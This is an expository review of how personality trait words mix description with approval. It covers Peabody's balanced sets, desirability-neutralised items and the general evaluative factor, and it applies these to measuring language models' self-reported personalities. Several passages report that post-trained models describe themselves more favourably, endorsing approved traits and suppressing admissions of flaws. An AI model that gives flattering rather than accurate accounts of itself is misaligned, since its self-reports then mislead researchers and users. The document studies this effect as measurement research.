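# Separating evaluative from descriptive content in trait items for language models

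## How trait words mix description with approval

Trait words are adjectives, such as *cautious* or *rash*, that describe how someone tends to behave. Most of them also express approval or disapproval of that behaviour. Psychologists have tried to separate the two since at least the 1950s, because a person filling in a personality questionnaire can respond to the behaviour an item describes or to how good the answer will look. The same difficulty now arises when researchers give large language models questionnaires written for people and read the scores as a personality profile. A model that scores high on "cautious" and low on "rash" may be careful, or it may only be describing itself favourably.

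Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, call the two parts of a personality judgement its descriptive and evaluative aspects. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who contrasted "This strawberry is sweet", a description, with "This is a good strawberry", an evaluation. A speaker can easily make one remark about a strawberry without the other. With people, a single adjective usually does both, so anyone who wants to pull them apart needs several adjectives. Four are enough:

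| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes few risks** | cautious | timid |
| **Takes many risks** | bold | rash |

A *balanced set* is four words that pair each of two opposite descriptions with both approval and disapproval. The psychologist Dean Peabody introduced the method in 1967. Words in the same row of the table describe roughly the same behaviour but differ in approval. For example, "cautious" and "timid" both describe people who avoid risk, but only "cautious" is a compliment. Words in the same column describe different behaviour with the same verdict. Words on a diagonal differ in both, so "cautious" and "rash" are a *confounded pair*, as are "bold" and "timid".

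Suppose a model agrees that it is cautious and denies that it is rash. It would give these answers if it avoided risk, but also if it had no particular attitude to risk and accepted every compliment and rejected every criticism. Its answers on timid and bold separate the two cases. A respondent describing itself as risk-averse should admit to some timidity and claim less boldness, while one that only flatters itself should claim to be bold as well as cautious. Saucier and colleagues point out that ordinary personality scales miss this difference because they would treat cautious–rash and bold–timid as two independent traits, each mixing description with approval.

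### Items, keying and desirability

A *trait item* is a word or statement that respondents rate as a description of themselves or someone else. Several items on one trait form a scale, and researchers treat the scale score as a measure of a construct, which *Construct-irrelevant item attributes* (Widhiarso, Steyer and Perossa, 2025) defines as a theoretical representation of something that nobody can observe directly. Wording can affect answers even when the construct stays the same. The paper's examples for orderliness include "I try to stay organized" and "I have never been disorganized in my life", which the same person would answer differently.

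*Keying* is the direction in which an item counts. Agreement with a forward-keyed item adds to the trait score, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item subtracts from it. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tests several models with a questionnaire in which "I get chores done right away" is a forward-keyed item for conscientiousness and "I break rules" is a reverse-keyed one. Reverse keying protects a score against a respondent that agrees with everything, but not against one that agrees with approving words and disagrees with disapproving ones. On a scale for caution, that respondent agrees with "cautious" and disagrees with "rash", and both answers raise its score.

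*Desirability* is how good people, or models acting as raters, judge a trait to be, so desirability ratings measure the evaluative content of a trait word. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic is for an adult on a nine-point scale, using the same framing as earlier studies with human raters. The ratings depend on the exact question asked. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) has separate instructions for social desirability, which is how an admission would make the respondent look, and valence, which is how pleasant the thing admitted would be to have. For example, a private struggle is unpleasant, but other people may feel neutral or sympathetic toward someone who discloses it.

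### Four ratings, four numbers

Let *c*, *t*, *b* and *r* stand for a model's ratings of itself on cautious, timid, bold and rash. They yield four quantities:

| Quantity | Formula | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (M) | (c + t + b + r) / 4 | a habit of giving high or low numbers |
| Descriptive contrast (D) | (c + t)/2 − (b + r)/2 | describing oneself as taking few risks |
| Evaluative contrast (E) | (c + b)/2 − (t + r)/2 | describing oneself favourably |
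| Interaction (I) | (c + r)/2 − (t + b)/2 | a descriptive gap that differs between approving and disapproving words |

The mean, M, is affected by *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item. A model that adds a point to every rating raises M by one but doesn't change D, E or I, because the added points cancel. They cancel exactly only when the ratings aren't too close to the ends of the scale, since a 7 on a seven-point scale can't be raised.

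Subtraction shows what a confounded pair measures:

- c − r = D + E
- t − b = D − E

Both equations hold whatever the size of the interaction, because cautious and rash enter I with the same sign, and so do timid and bold. Comparing cautious with rash therefore gives the sum of the quantity of interest and the nuisance. Repeating the same two questions makes the estimate of this sum more precise but does not separate its parts.

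Two confounded pairs together are enough to separate description from approval. Half the sum of (c − r) and (t − b) is D, the descriptive part, and half their difference is E, the evaluative part. Tremmel and Wahl (2023), in *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, used this structure with spending in place of risk. *Thrifty* and *stingy* both describe someone who spends little, and *generous* and *extravagant* someone who spends a lot, but *thrifty* and *generous* are the approving words. Participants placed leaders between thrifty and extravagant, and again between stingy and generous. Tremmel and Wahl combined the two ratings to measure approval without the participants knowing they were supplying it. A study of whether traits differ can use the same ratings to calculate the descriptive part instead.

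The interaction, I, affects how to read D. The gap between the two approving words, c − b, equals D + I, and the gap between the two disapproving words, t − r, equals D − I. When I is zero, the two gaps are equal and D describes both. If a model rates itself 6 on cautious and 2 on bold, timid and rash, then D, E and I are all 2. Here D is the average of a gap of 4 between cautious and bold and a gap of 0 between timid and rash. The model has endorsed one flattering word, which is hardly a general description of itself as averse to risk.

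Here are three invented models, rated from 1 to 7. Each has a mean of 3.5 and no interaction.

| | Cautious | Timid | Bold | Rash | Cautious − rash | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model C | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

On the confounded pair, A looks more careful than B, by 5 to 3. Their descriptive contrasts are equal, so the whole gap comes from E. A rates itself a point higher than B on both approving words and a point lower on both disapproving ones. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) describe the same effect in humans, using two imaginary people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair, who are equally extraverted. Jill rates only the behaviour in each item. Jack also considers how popular the item seems, so his ratings differ from hers.

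Model C shows the opposite error. It gives the same ratings as A on cautious and rash, so a test with only those two words would find no difference between them. But C also calls itself timid more readily than bold, and its D is 3, compared with 1 for A. B and C make the cleanest comparison because their descriptive contrasts differ by 2 while their evaluative contrasts are equal.

D cancels approval only to the extent that the words at its two poles are equally desirable. Suppose raters score the desirability of cautious at 7, timid at 4, bold at 6 and rash at 2. The low-risk words then average 5.5 and the high-risk words 4. A model whose self-ratings rose by half a point for every point of desirability would get a D of 0.75 even if it had no leaning toward or away from risk. The four words therefore need desirability ratings before anyone interprets D. A model can also describe itself as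 risk-averse, in both flattering and unflattering words, and still not behave that way.

### When good traits rise together

Real questionnaires have dozens or hundreds of items, and researchers use factor analysis to find a few dimensions that account for how the answers rise and fall together. A *general evaluative factor* is a single dimension on which desirable traits rise together and undesirable ones fall. The change from Model B to Model A fits this pattern. According to Saucier and colleagues, the first factor in fairly representative sets of trait adjectives tends to be general evaluation, possibly combined with the main descriptive tendency in the words. Analysts usually then rotate the factors, redrawing the dimensions so that each item belongs mainly to one of them. With five factors, this typically yields the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness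 and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Rotation spreads the approval over the five dimensions rather than removing it, and Saucier and colleagues remark that one might easily take the Big Five for "five ways of doing one thing".

This bears on *discriminant validity*, the evidence that measures of different traits measure different things. The usual check is whether scores for the same trait on two questionnaires correlate much more strongly than scores for different traits. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports this check for 18 models, each of which answered as 1,250 simulated respondents with varied biographies and instructions. The study set a threshold of 0.40 for the gap between the average same-trait and different-trait correlations. GPT-4o passed, with averages of 0.90 and 0.42, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, with 0.84 and 0.55.

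A shared evaluative component would raise the correlations between different traits, but so would real overlap between the traits, which are weakly related in people too. Approval could also explain the high same-trait correlation, because both questionnaires attach approval to the same ends of the same traits, and a respondent that followed approval would answer both alike. But approval alone would make different traits correlate about as strongly as the same trait does. The gap between the same-trait and different-trait correlations for GPT-4o therefore suggests that its answers contain some content specific to each trait, at least when it plays a range of simulated people. The gap doesn't show how far the model's own self-description differs from another model's.

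### Confounded word lists in language-model research

The trait lists in use with language models seldom cross description with approval. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, tested whether models that fill in missing words link traits more strongly to men or to women. They sorted trait words from earlier psychological work into positive and negative lists. Four of the oppositions look like this:

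| Trait | Positive list | Negative list |
|---|---|---|
| Extroversion | bold | timid |
| Order | cautious | reckless |
| Agreeableness | generous | stingy |
| Conscientiousness | thrifty | extravagant |

"Bold" and "cautious" describe opposite attitudes to risk, and both count as positive. If a model linked men to "bold" and women to "timid", the result could reflect a stereotype about risk or a more favourable view of men, and it would be impossible to tell which from these lists. Whether a word counts as positive also depends on its heading. "Assertive" is positive under extroversion and negative under serenity, and "conservative" is positive under order and negative under empathy.

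*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* lists 104 adjectives for instructing a model to take on a trait, and it makes the same pairings for boldness and for spending. Bold marks the high end of assertiveness, a component of extraversion, and timid marks the low end. Generous and stingy mark the high and low ends of agreeableness, while thrifty and extravagant mark the high and low ends of conscientiousness. The two approving words, generous and thrifty, each raise a score, and the two disapproving words each lower one. If a researcher adds the two trait scores for these four words, the description of spending cancels and twice the evaluative contrast remains. Agreeableness and conscientiousness will then tend to rise together in any model that describes itself favourably, regardless of how it would spend money.

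Fitz and colleagues built prompts from the same list. To produce low conscientiousness, they told a model that it was extremely irresponsible, lazy, negligent and careless, among other things, and its scores on several tests of capability and safety fell. A prompt like this combines a trait with general badness. A trait vector, the difference between a model's average internal activations under two such prompts, would therefore reflect both.

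After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on instructions, example answers and human preferences to make it a useful assistant. This stage, called post-training, makes the mixing of description with approval in trait words a serious problem because it favours helpful and inoffensive answers. It can therefore shift a model's self-description towards approving words, whether or not the model's other behaviour changes to match.

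The evidence fits this, though unevenly. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models, which had not gone through post-training, with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, 0.5 higher on agreeableness and 1 lower on neuroticism, all in the approved direction. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly, which a uniform shift towards approved traits would not predict.

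Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, compared 67 models before and after post-training. Agreement with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning rose in 62 of them, and the average increase across all 67 was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with statements about distress, loss of control and personal flaws barely changed on average, though larger post-trained models endorsed such statements less than smaller ones did. Plisiecki and colleagues liken this suppression to socially desirable responding in people, except that whoever prepared the training data has managed the impression on the model's behalf.

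### Three ways to hold desirability constant

The balanced set crosses desirability with description. It keeps words that carry strong approval or disapproval and arranges them so that the approval cancels in D, while E can still be measured separately. Rewriting removes approval from the item itself. Bäckström and Björklund, for example, changed "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others", and *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* reports a mean desirability of 5.67 for items neutralised in this way, against 6.55 for ordinary ones. Pairing keeps the wording but changes the task. In a *forced-choice* format, the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each alone, and if the two are equally desirable, neither looks like the better answer. Okada and colleagues paired statements from different traits, so each response reflected the relative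 strength of two traits, and they needed a statistical model to recover a level for each.

Crossing depends the most on the available vocabulary, and some traits have no neat set of four words. For example, it is hard to think of an approving word for a person who lies often. According to the abstract of *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), Peabody's 1967 study left out the adjectives for which he could not separate evaluation from description. Bäckström and Björklund say they prefer to rewrite items because suitable words are scarce. However, a neutral rewrite may no longer describe quite the same behaviour. For example, needing to help others is not obviously the same as loving to help them.

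Robert McCrae and Paul Costa objected in 1983 that removing desirability from personality ratings tends to make them worse at predicting other things, because people who describe themselves as having bad traits sometimes do have them. Saucier and colleagues accept that removing desirability "removes important substance, not just style". The same could hold for language models. A model that describes itself unfavourably may behave worse than one that does not, in which case a difference in E is a finding and should not be discarded as response bias. Saucier and colleagues suggest adding an evaluative measure to the descriptive ones when good and bad qualities are the focus. A balanced set needs no extra questions for this, because the four ratings that give D also give E.

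## What studies of people found when desirability was held constant

### Inferring one trait from another

Dean Peabody's 1967 study used balanced sets in a *trait inference* task. Participants learned that a person had one trait, such as being cautious, and judged how likely the same person was to have another. Because they were judging an imaginary person rather than themselves, they had no reason to make anyone look good, and their answers showed how they connected the words.

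A balanced set shows whether they connect words by description or by approval. If the person is cautious, then timid matches in description only, bold matches in approval only, and rash matches in neither. Let *d* be the amount by which a descriptive match raises the judged likelihood and a mismatch lowers it, and let *e* be the same amount for approval. In a simple additive model, the judgements relative to the average would be:

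| A cautious person is also... | Description | Approval | Judged likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| timid | matches | differs | d − e |
| bold | differs | matches | e − d |
| rash | differs | differs | −d − e |

The gap between timid and bold is 2(*d* − *e*), so it shows which influence is larger but not the size of either. The ratings for rash make it possible to calculate both, because *d* is half the gap between timid and rash, and *e* is half the gap between bold and rash. For example, if participants rate timid at 5, bold at 4.6 and rash at 2 on a seven-point scale, then *d* is 1.5 and *e* is 1.3. Someone who only counted how often timid was rated above bold would conclude that description always has more influence, and would miss that approval has nearly as much.

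Peabody concluded in 1967 that description influenced trait inferences more than evaluation did. Saucier and colleagues note that social psychologists typically take the opposite view, treating evaluation as the dominant part of how people perceive each other. Papers by Rosenberg and Olshan and by Felipe challenged Peabody's conclusion in 1970. In a reappraisal that year, Peabody found the two influences comparable across many traits. This weaker finding still justifies the method, because *d* would be close to zero if people inferred traits from approval alone.

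Peabody (1968) soon applied the method to real groups in *Group Judgments in the Philippines*. Filipinos and Chinese people living in the Philippines judged their own group, each other's, Americans and Japanese on 14 pairs of scales that separated description from approval. The two sets of judges tended to agree about what each group was like but disagree about how good it was. For example, they judged the Japanese to be assertive and tight in controlling their impulses, and the Filipinos to be unassertive and looser.

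This is good evidence that the descriptive part of a trait judgement has content of its own, because leftover noise would not produce agreement between judges who disagree about who is admirable. It is not evidence that the descriptions were accurate, since people who live in the same country can learn the same stereotypes.

### The traits that Peabody left out

The words that Peabody could not balance in 1967 were mostly about achievement and affiliation. These are hard to balance because English has many compliments for hard-working or friendly people and many criticisms of lazy or cold ones, but few words that praise someone for making little effort or criticise someone for being friendly.

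Peabody added these words in 1984, in *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences*. Ten undergraduates made inferences from 120 traits (30 new) to 55 scales (15 new). Factor analysis of the traits produced three larger descriptive dimensions. Factor analysis of the scales produced dimensions that mixed description with evaluation, but Peabody could rotate them into one general evaluative dimension and the descriptive ones.

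Rotating factors in this way doesn't change how well they fit the data, because the mixed and separated versions only place different axes through the same judgements. The 1984 result therefore shows that description can be separated from evaluation, even with the awkward words included, but not that people separate the two in their own thinking.

The dimensions matched only three of the Big Five. Peabody suggested the discrepancy might come from the choice of words, or from a difference between judging people and judging how traits go together. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) tested the second possibility by keeping the words fixed. They chose 57 pairs of opposites, such as bold–timid and warm–cold, to represent common trait adjectives, and analysed seven sets of ratings. In five, students rated themselves or people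 they knew. In the other two, judges rated how similar the words were in meaning.

Versions of the Big Five appeared in all seven sets, so both kinds of judgement have a similar structure, but judgements about words tended to be simpler. Two of the four judges who rated similarity of meaning gave the neutral answer most of the time and saw links only within small groups of scales. Their ratings produced six distinct factors. The other two saw links almost everywhere, and their ratings produced essentially three factors. A judge's habits can change how many traits seem to exist, even when the words stay the same.

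The three largest factors were similar enough across all the data sets for Peabody and Goldberg to transform them into general evaluation and two descriptive dimensions. One is *tight versus loose*, with thrifty and stingy at one end and generous and extravagant at the other. The other is *assertive versus unassertive*, with bold and rash at one end and cautious and timid at the other.

The size of the evaluative part depended heavily on who was being judged. At Swarthmore College, 126 students rated themselves, someone they liked and someone they did not like. Agreeableness, the factor that best separates liked from disliked people, accounted for these shares of the variation in ratings:

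| People rated | Share due to agreeableness |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 9% |
| Liked acquaintances | 13% |
| Disliked acquaintances | 11% |
| Liked and disliked acquaintances together | 23% |

A characteristic that varies little within a sample can't explain much of the variation in that sample, a problem statisticians call *restriction of range*. A weak evaluative factor may therefore mean that the raters ignored how much they approved of people, or that everyone they rated was about equally likeable. The second explanation could well apply to any set of language models whose developers all trained them to be pleasant.

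Later work found balanced sets for at least some of the missing traits. *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation* describes a study in which 619 participants responded to 120 adjectives in 30 sets of four. Its set for achievement-striving is *unambitious*, *easy-going*, *driven* and *workaholic*. *Easy-going* is the approving word for low ambition, and *workaholic* is the disapproving word for high ambition. A lack of suitable words is thus less of a barrier than the 1967 omissions suggest, although the words fit the trait only loosely. Someone can be easy-going in company and still very ambitious, so low ambition and a relaxed manner will both raise the rating for *easy-going*.

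### Removing approval from hundreds of words at once

Saucier and colleagues started with ordinary trait adjectives, rather than the carefully chosen words that balanced sets need, and removed approval from the ratings afterwards. In their English data, 320 American students rated themselves on 435 adjectives, and 316 of those students also rated someone they knew well and liked. The researchers also had German data on 430 adjectives, with 393 self-ratings and 382 ratings by acquaintances.

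Factor analysis gives each word a loading, which shows how strongly the word is associated with a factor. Before desirability was held constant, the loadings on the first unrotated factor correlated between 0.93 and 0.97 with how desirable other judges considered the words. The largest factor in the ratings was therefore almost the same as general evaluation, in both languages and for both self-ratings and ratings of others.

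To remove it, they fitted a line for each participant that predicted the person's ratings from the desirability of the words. The slope of this line shows how much the person favours approving words, so it measures the same thing as the evaluative contrast but uses hundreds of words instead of four. They then subtracted each predicted rating from the actual one. Suppose the line predicts a 5 for cautious and a 3 for timid, and the participant gave 6 and 4. Both remainders are +1, and both count towards a description of the person as risk-averse.

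Saucier and colleagues analysed the covariances, not the correlations, of what remained after desirability was removed, and they cite Rosenberg and Olshan's 1970 paper among their reasons. Strongly evaluative words lose much of their variation when desirability is removed, and what is left may be mostly noise. Correlations magnify that noise because they rescale every word to the same amount of variation.

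Two descriptive dimensions appeared in both languages. When Saucier and colleagues split the German adjectives into two halves and compared the resulting factors, each of the two dimensions correlated 0.96 across the halves. With four factors, the weakest correlation fell to 0.76. The dimensions matched the ones Peabody had found with balanced sets, except that the American and German axes were about 45 degrees apart on the same plane. Here are the most and least desirable of the six words that Saucier and colleagues list for each pole:

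| Pole | American words | German words, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | confident, domineering | determined, pretentious |
| Unassertive | meek, insecure | mild-tempered, non-combative |
| Tight | orderly, punctual | self-disciplined, stingy |
| Loose | social, disorganized | generous, wavering |

People approve of confidence and disapprove of domineering behavior, but the words "confident" and "domineering" group together once desirability is held constant. In the German list, "extravagant" and "generous" are also both at the loose pole, while "stingy" is at the tight pole. This reproduces most of the spending example, although nobody arranged the words in advance.

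With approval removed from the ratings, the words at each pole were still unbalanced in desirability. The American words at the tight pole were all desirable, while those at the unassertive pole were mainly undesirable. Adding up the ratings for each pole would therefore make the totals reflect approval again. To prevent this, Saucier and colleagues added four or five words to each list to bring its average desirability to about 5 on a nine-point scale.

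They also tested whether descriptive scores are more accurate, using self-ratings from 361 German participants and a rating of each participant by an acquaintance. They compared six-word sets that represented the descriptive dimensions, the Big Five, or the first, evaluative factor.

| Six-word scales | Agreement between self and acquaintance | Corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 0.56 | 0.86 |
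| Big Five | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| General evaluation | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The correction divides each correlation by the highest value it could have reached, given how consistently people answered the six words. It raises the correlations for the descriptive scales most, because those scales were the least reliable, and it can make them too high. For the words that were both loose and unassertive, the observed correlation was 0.51 and the reliabilities were about 0.50, which gives a corrected correlation of 1.00. That would mean people and their acquaintances agree perfectly, which is not believable, and Saucier and colleagues warn against reading the corrected figures uncritically.

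Without the correction, the descriptive scales beat the Big Five by only 0.04, a third of their lead over the evaluative scales. People and their acquaintances agree more about what someone is like than about how good that person is, as Peabody's judges did in the Philippines.

*Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurment* (Pettersson, 2012), a doctoral dissertation, compared traits with behaviour, interests and genes. Once Pettersson controlled for evaluation, traits overlapped with everyday behaviour and reported interests in what the dissertation describes as more sensible patterns, though which patterns count as sensible is partly a matter of judgement. The genetic test gave a clearer, negative result. Personality traits and the specific genes studied shared less than one percent of their variation, both before and after Pettersson controlled for evaluation.

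In ordinary questionnaires, good traits sit at one end of a dimension and bad ones at the other. In the same dissertation, this pattern changed when desirability was held constant. For markers of disordered personality, the remaining factors had negative traits at both ends. For emotions, words about positive feeling grouped with words about anger. A dimension running from good to bad would separate these emotions, but both can go with moving towards something instead of withdrawing from it.

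### Rewriting the items

Using only neutral words would also avoid the problem, but there are few of them. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language* (Leistner, Hommel and colleagues, 2025), 187 people described themselves and others in their own words, which yielded 876 usable descriptors. Another 456 people rated the descriptors' properties, with about 15 raters for each word and property. The desirability ratings had two peaks, one negative and one positive, with fewer ratings in between. Ratings of the other five properties, such as how easily an observer can see the trait, did not have this shape.

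Raters also agreed far more about desirability than about any other property. The reliability of their averaged ratings was 0.98 for desirability and between 0.57 and 0.79 for the other properties. People evidently find it easy to say whether a trait word is a compliment. GPT-4o's desirability ratings were close to the human ones, but its ratings of some other properties differed more.

Researchers can reword full statements more freely than single adjectives. Martin Bäckström and Fredrik Björklund call their method of rewriting statements *evaluative neutralisation*. For instance, changing a love of helping into a need to help keeps the reference to helping but makes it sound less virtuous.

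The researchers choose which items to rewrite by *item popularity*, the average rating people give an item after negatively keyed items are reverse-scored. In three Swedish samples, Bäckström and Björklund found that more popular items tended to correlate more strongly with scales of socially desirable responding. In a set of 100 adjectives, for example, popularity correlated 0.51 with how strongly an item was related to impression management, the deliberate effort to look good. An item that nearly everyone endorses may therefore be evaluatively loaded, and researchers can identify such items without collecting separate desirability ratings.

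Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009), in *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, tested the idea first. The Big Five should in theory be independent, but their scores correlate. Across three questionnaires, a single general factor related to desirability accounted for almost all of what the five had in common. When they rewrote the items of one questionnaire, the five-factor structure remained. People who scored low on social desirability answered the old and new items similarly, while those who scored high changed their answers considerably more. This is what one would expect if the rewriting made the items less flattering without changing the trait they measured, since a change in the trait should have affected both groups' answers.

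In 2013, Bäckström and Björklund tested whether the method depends on expert judgement by having psychology undergraduates rewrite the items. Seventy students each rewrote ten items in 15 minutes, and 72 other students rated the results for desirability. The researchers randomly drew 99 of the rewrites that were rated significantly less desirable than their originals. Then 127 people rated themselves on these and on 50 of the original items, and the researchers kept eight of the new items for each trait.

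| | Original items | Neutralised items |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the five traits | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Variation explained by the first component | 27.8% | 19.8% |
| Average correlation with self-deception | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Average correlation with impression management | 0.28 | 0.18 |

The *first component* is the single dimension that captures the most variation across all the items, so it is a rough measure of a general factor. Self-deception here means an honestly held but over-favourable view of oneself.

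The drop in the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.09 overstates how close the traits came to independence, because it partly reflects correlations that changed sign. All ten correlations between traits were positive in the original questionnaire, but in the new one, openness correlated −0.27 with conscientiousness and −0.22 with agreeableness. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.27 to about 0.18.

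A general evaluative factor requires desirable traits to rise together, so negative correlations count against it, and 0.09 is a fair summary of the evidence for one. The figure of 0.18 is better for judging whether the five traits are independent, and it shows that they are not.

Lower reliability explains little of the change. The neutral items were less consistent, especially those for openness, and less consistent scales correlate less with other measures. But given the reliabilities Bäckström and Björklund report, this alone would have reduced the average correlation only from 0.27 to about 0.23. Scores on the old and new versions of the same trait correlated between 0.60 and 0.84, so the new scales still measured something close to what the originals measured.

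Emotional stability was an exception, as its correlation with self-deception rose from 0.58 to 0.66 after neutralisation. Bäckström and Björklund point out that scales of desirable responding may measure real personality as well as bias. Someone who is calm and rarely worries will honestly give many of the answers that look self-deceiving. If the scales do measure personality, a study that statistically removes a "desirability" score from emotional stability will also remove part of the trait.

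Neutral items might still predict less, as McCrae and Costa argued about removing desirability in general. *Criterion validity is maintained when items are evaluatively neutralized* (Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén, 2014) compared an original questionnaire with its neutral version on three sets of self-rated behaviours. The two versions predicted the behaviours about equally well, and the neutral one again had lower correlations between its traits. The original version's relations to the behaviours also depended more on how desirable those behaviours were, so part of its predictive power probably came from people describing themselves favourably in both the questionnaire and the behaviour ratings.

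That result answers the objection only for behaviour that people report about themselves. It leaves open how the two versions would compare against behaviour that somebody else observed. People can flatter themselves both when they rate their traits and when they report their behaviour, which should if anything have favoured the original items, yet those items had no overall advantage.

Bäckström (2021), in *The NB5I*, turned the method into a full questionnaire with 120 neutral items. Its five factors correlated less with one another than those of a standard inventory, and it captured the same personality variation. Bäckström recommends such questionnaires mainly for research on how traits are structured and on whether measures of different traits really differ. In the 2013 paper, he and Björklund allow that evaluative items might work better for selecting job candidates.

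### What the general factor measures

If scores on desirable traits rise together in ordinary questionnaires, there could be several causes. The psychologists Janek Musek and J. Philippe Rushton treated the factor these traits share as a real trait, the *general factor of personality*. On the evolutionary version of this view, natural selection favoured socially desirable traits because they increase fitness, so people who have one tend to have the others. Bäckström, in a report on his research project, describes this factor as "practically the same" as the evaluative factor he measures by comparing ordinary items with neutral ones, so both sides are arguing about the same statistical pattern.

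*Is the general factor of personality based on evaluative responding?* (2016) reports an experiment that varied how evaluative the items were. If a general factor stands above the five traits in a hierarchy, a questionnaire that measures the five should also pick up the general factor. The researchers found a robust general factor in a standard questionnaire, but an unreliable one after they neutralised the items. The factor came back when they made the neutral items evaluative again.

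This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the factor and a desirability scale, because the researchers changed the wording and the factor changed with it. It shows that evaluative wording is enough to produce a general factor and that the five traits alone are not. Someone who thinks the general factor is a real trait could reply that evaluative items are better at detecting it. Perhaps some people really are more effective and better liked than others, but can report this only when an item mentions success or virtue.

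Ratings by other people help to test that reply. If the general factor were a visible trait, people with more of it should also look better to those who know them. In 2014, Bäckström and Björklund measured evaluation for each of the five traits by subtracting answers to neutral items from answers to evaluative ones. The five measures formed a general factor in both self-ratings and peer ratings, but the two factors did not correlate, so people who described themselves more favourably than their neutral answers implied got no extra favour from their peers.

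The finding seems to conflict with the German data, where self-ratings and acquaintance ratings on evaluative words correlated at 0.44, but the two studies used different measures. The German scales used the words that loaded most strongly on the first factor. Such a factor can include a descriptive tendency along with evaluation, and an acquaintance may agree with the self-rating because they recognise that tendency. Bäckström and Björklund removed much of this shared content by subtracting the neutral items. Differences between two scores are also usually less reliable than the scores themselves, which makes a correlation harder to detect. A zero correlation still counts against the view that the factor is a trait everybody can see.

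Critics have treated this kind of evidence as conclusive. Replication Index's *When Personality Psychologists Are High* (2019), a blog post, accuses Rushton of ignoring evidence from two earlier studies, DeYoung (2006) and Anusic and colleagues (2009), that the evaluative part of personality ratings is a rating bias. It also says Rushton confused a factor, which is an inferred common cause, with a scale, whose score is a sum of answers. A high total of desirable answers doesn't show that one underlying trait produced them. The distinction between factors and scales is sound, though the post is dismissive and calls this line of work pseudo-science.

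Balanced sets such as unambitious, easy-going, driven and workaholic also help to tell a trait from a bias. If a general factor reflected real ambition, ratings of driven and workaholic should rise together, because both words describe ambitious people. If it reflected approval, driven should rise with easy-going, although the two describe nearly opposite attitudes to achievement. Pettersson expects evaluation to produce this second pattern, because it can group items of opposite content if they seem similarly desirable. A questionnaire that contains only driven and unambitious cannot distinguish ambition from approval, because the two words differ in both content and desirability.

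Even so, the evaluative factor may not be entirely bias. In the same 2014 paper, Bäckström and Björklund found that it helped predict work performance beyond the Big Five, and they concluded that it contains some substance. It isn't clear what that substance is. Wanting to live up to other people's standards could make someone both describe themselves favourably and work harder. Self-presentation would then be a real disposition with consequences, but it would still not be evidence that the person is unusually calm, organised, warm and imaginative.

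Bäckström (2020) later proposed a more specific source in *Five-factor personality inventories have a competence-related higher-order factor*, arguing that many items ask how well someone does something as well as whether they do it. To invent an example, "talks to strangers" describes a behaviour, while "is good at talking to strangers" adds a claim of competence. Both experts and laypeople could tell the two kinds apart. Answers to the competence items created a general factor, and a model with one general competence factor described them better than one that also tied competence to the separate Big Five traits.

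The competence account overlaps with the evaluative one, since being good at something is desirable, but it leaves open whether a person who agrees with many competence items is boasting or is competent. Real competence would also help explain the link with work performance. However, other people should be able to see competence that shows at work, and the evaluative factor in self-ratings had no counterpart in peers' reports. The general factor most plausibly comes largely from wording and from how people like to see themselves, with a smaller part that reflects something real. The available studies don't provide a reliable estimate of how large each part is.

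### Trait words as statements of value

All of these methods assume that a trait word still describes something once the approval it conveys is removed. Some social psychologists doubt this. They think everyday trait terms mainly express a person's *social value*, meaning how likeable and how useful others find that person, and that what the terms seem to describe is secondary.

*Are Some Rabbits More Competent and Warm Than Others?* tests the view on pet rabbits. Descriptions of people often fall along two dimensions, roughly warmth and competence. If these dimensions record real features of human personality, there is no particular reason to expect them in descriptions of rabbits. Across three studies, students described rabbits in psychological terms, and both dimensions appeared. Information about a rabbit's social value (how desirable or useful it was) was enough to produce them.

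The rabbit studies show that people can generate a set of personality dimensions for targets that lack a human personality, so finding a familiar trait structure is not enough to conclude that a target has those traits. But the studies don't show that trait words are purely evaluative. The Filipino and Chinese judges disagreed about each group's value but still agreed about its traits, which would be hard to explain if the words expressed only value. Similarly, Leistner and colleagues give *meticulous* and *obsessive* as opposite ways of portraying the same behaviour, and the pair is useful only because people recognise the behaviour that both words describe.

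Even a balanced set of trait terms may not separate description from evaluation, because being likeable is distinct from being useful. Earlier work on how people perceive adjectives, including a 1968 study by Rosenberg and colleagues, suggested that social and intellectual approval are separate. Saucier and colleagues acknowledge that two evaluative dimensions could replace a single evaluative dimension and a descriptive one. The sum of the two would be general approval, and the difference between them, good in one way but bad in the other, would look like description.

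Suppose people regard cautious colleagues as pleasant and bold ones as effective, and rate both words 6 for overall desirability. A respondent who mainly wants to seem effective will prefer bold to cautious, and perhaps rash to timid, without having any attitude to risk. The descriptive contrast would show a leaning towards risk even though the words are balanced on overall desirability. A researcher would need separate ratings of how likeable and how useful each word makes a person sound to detect this.

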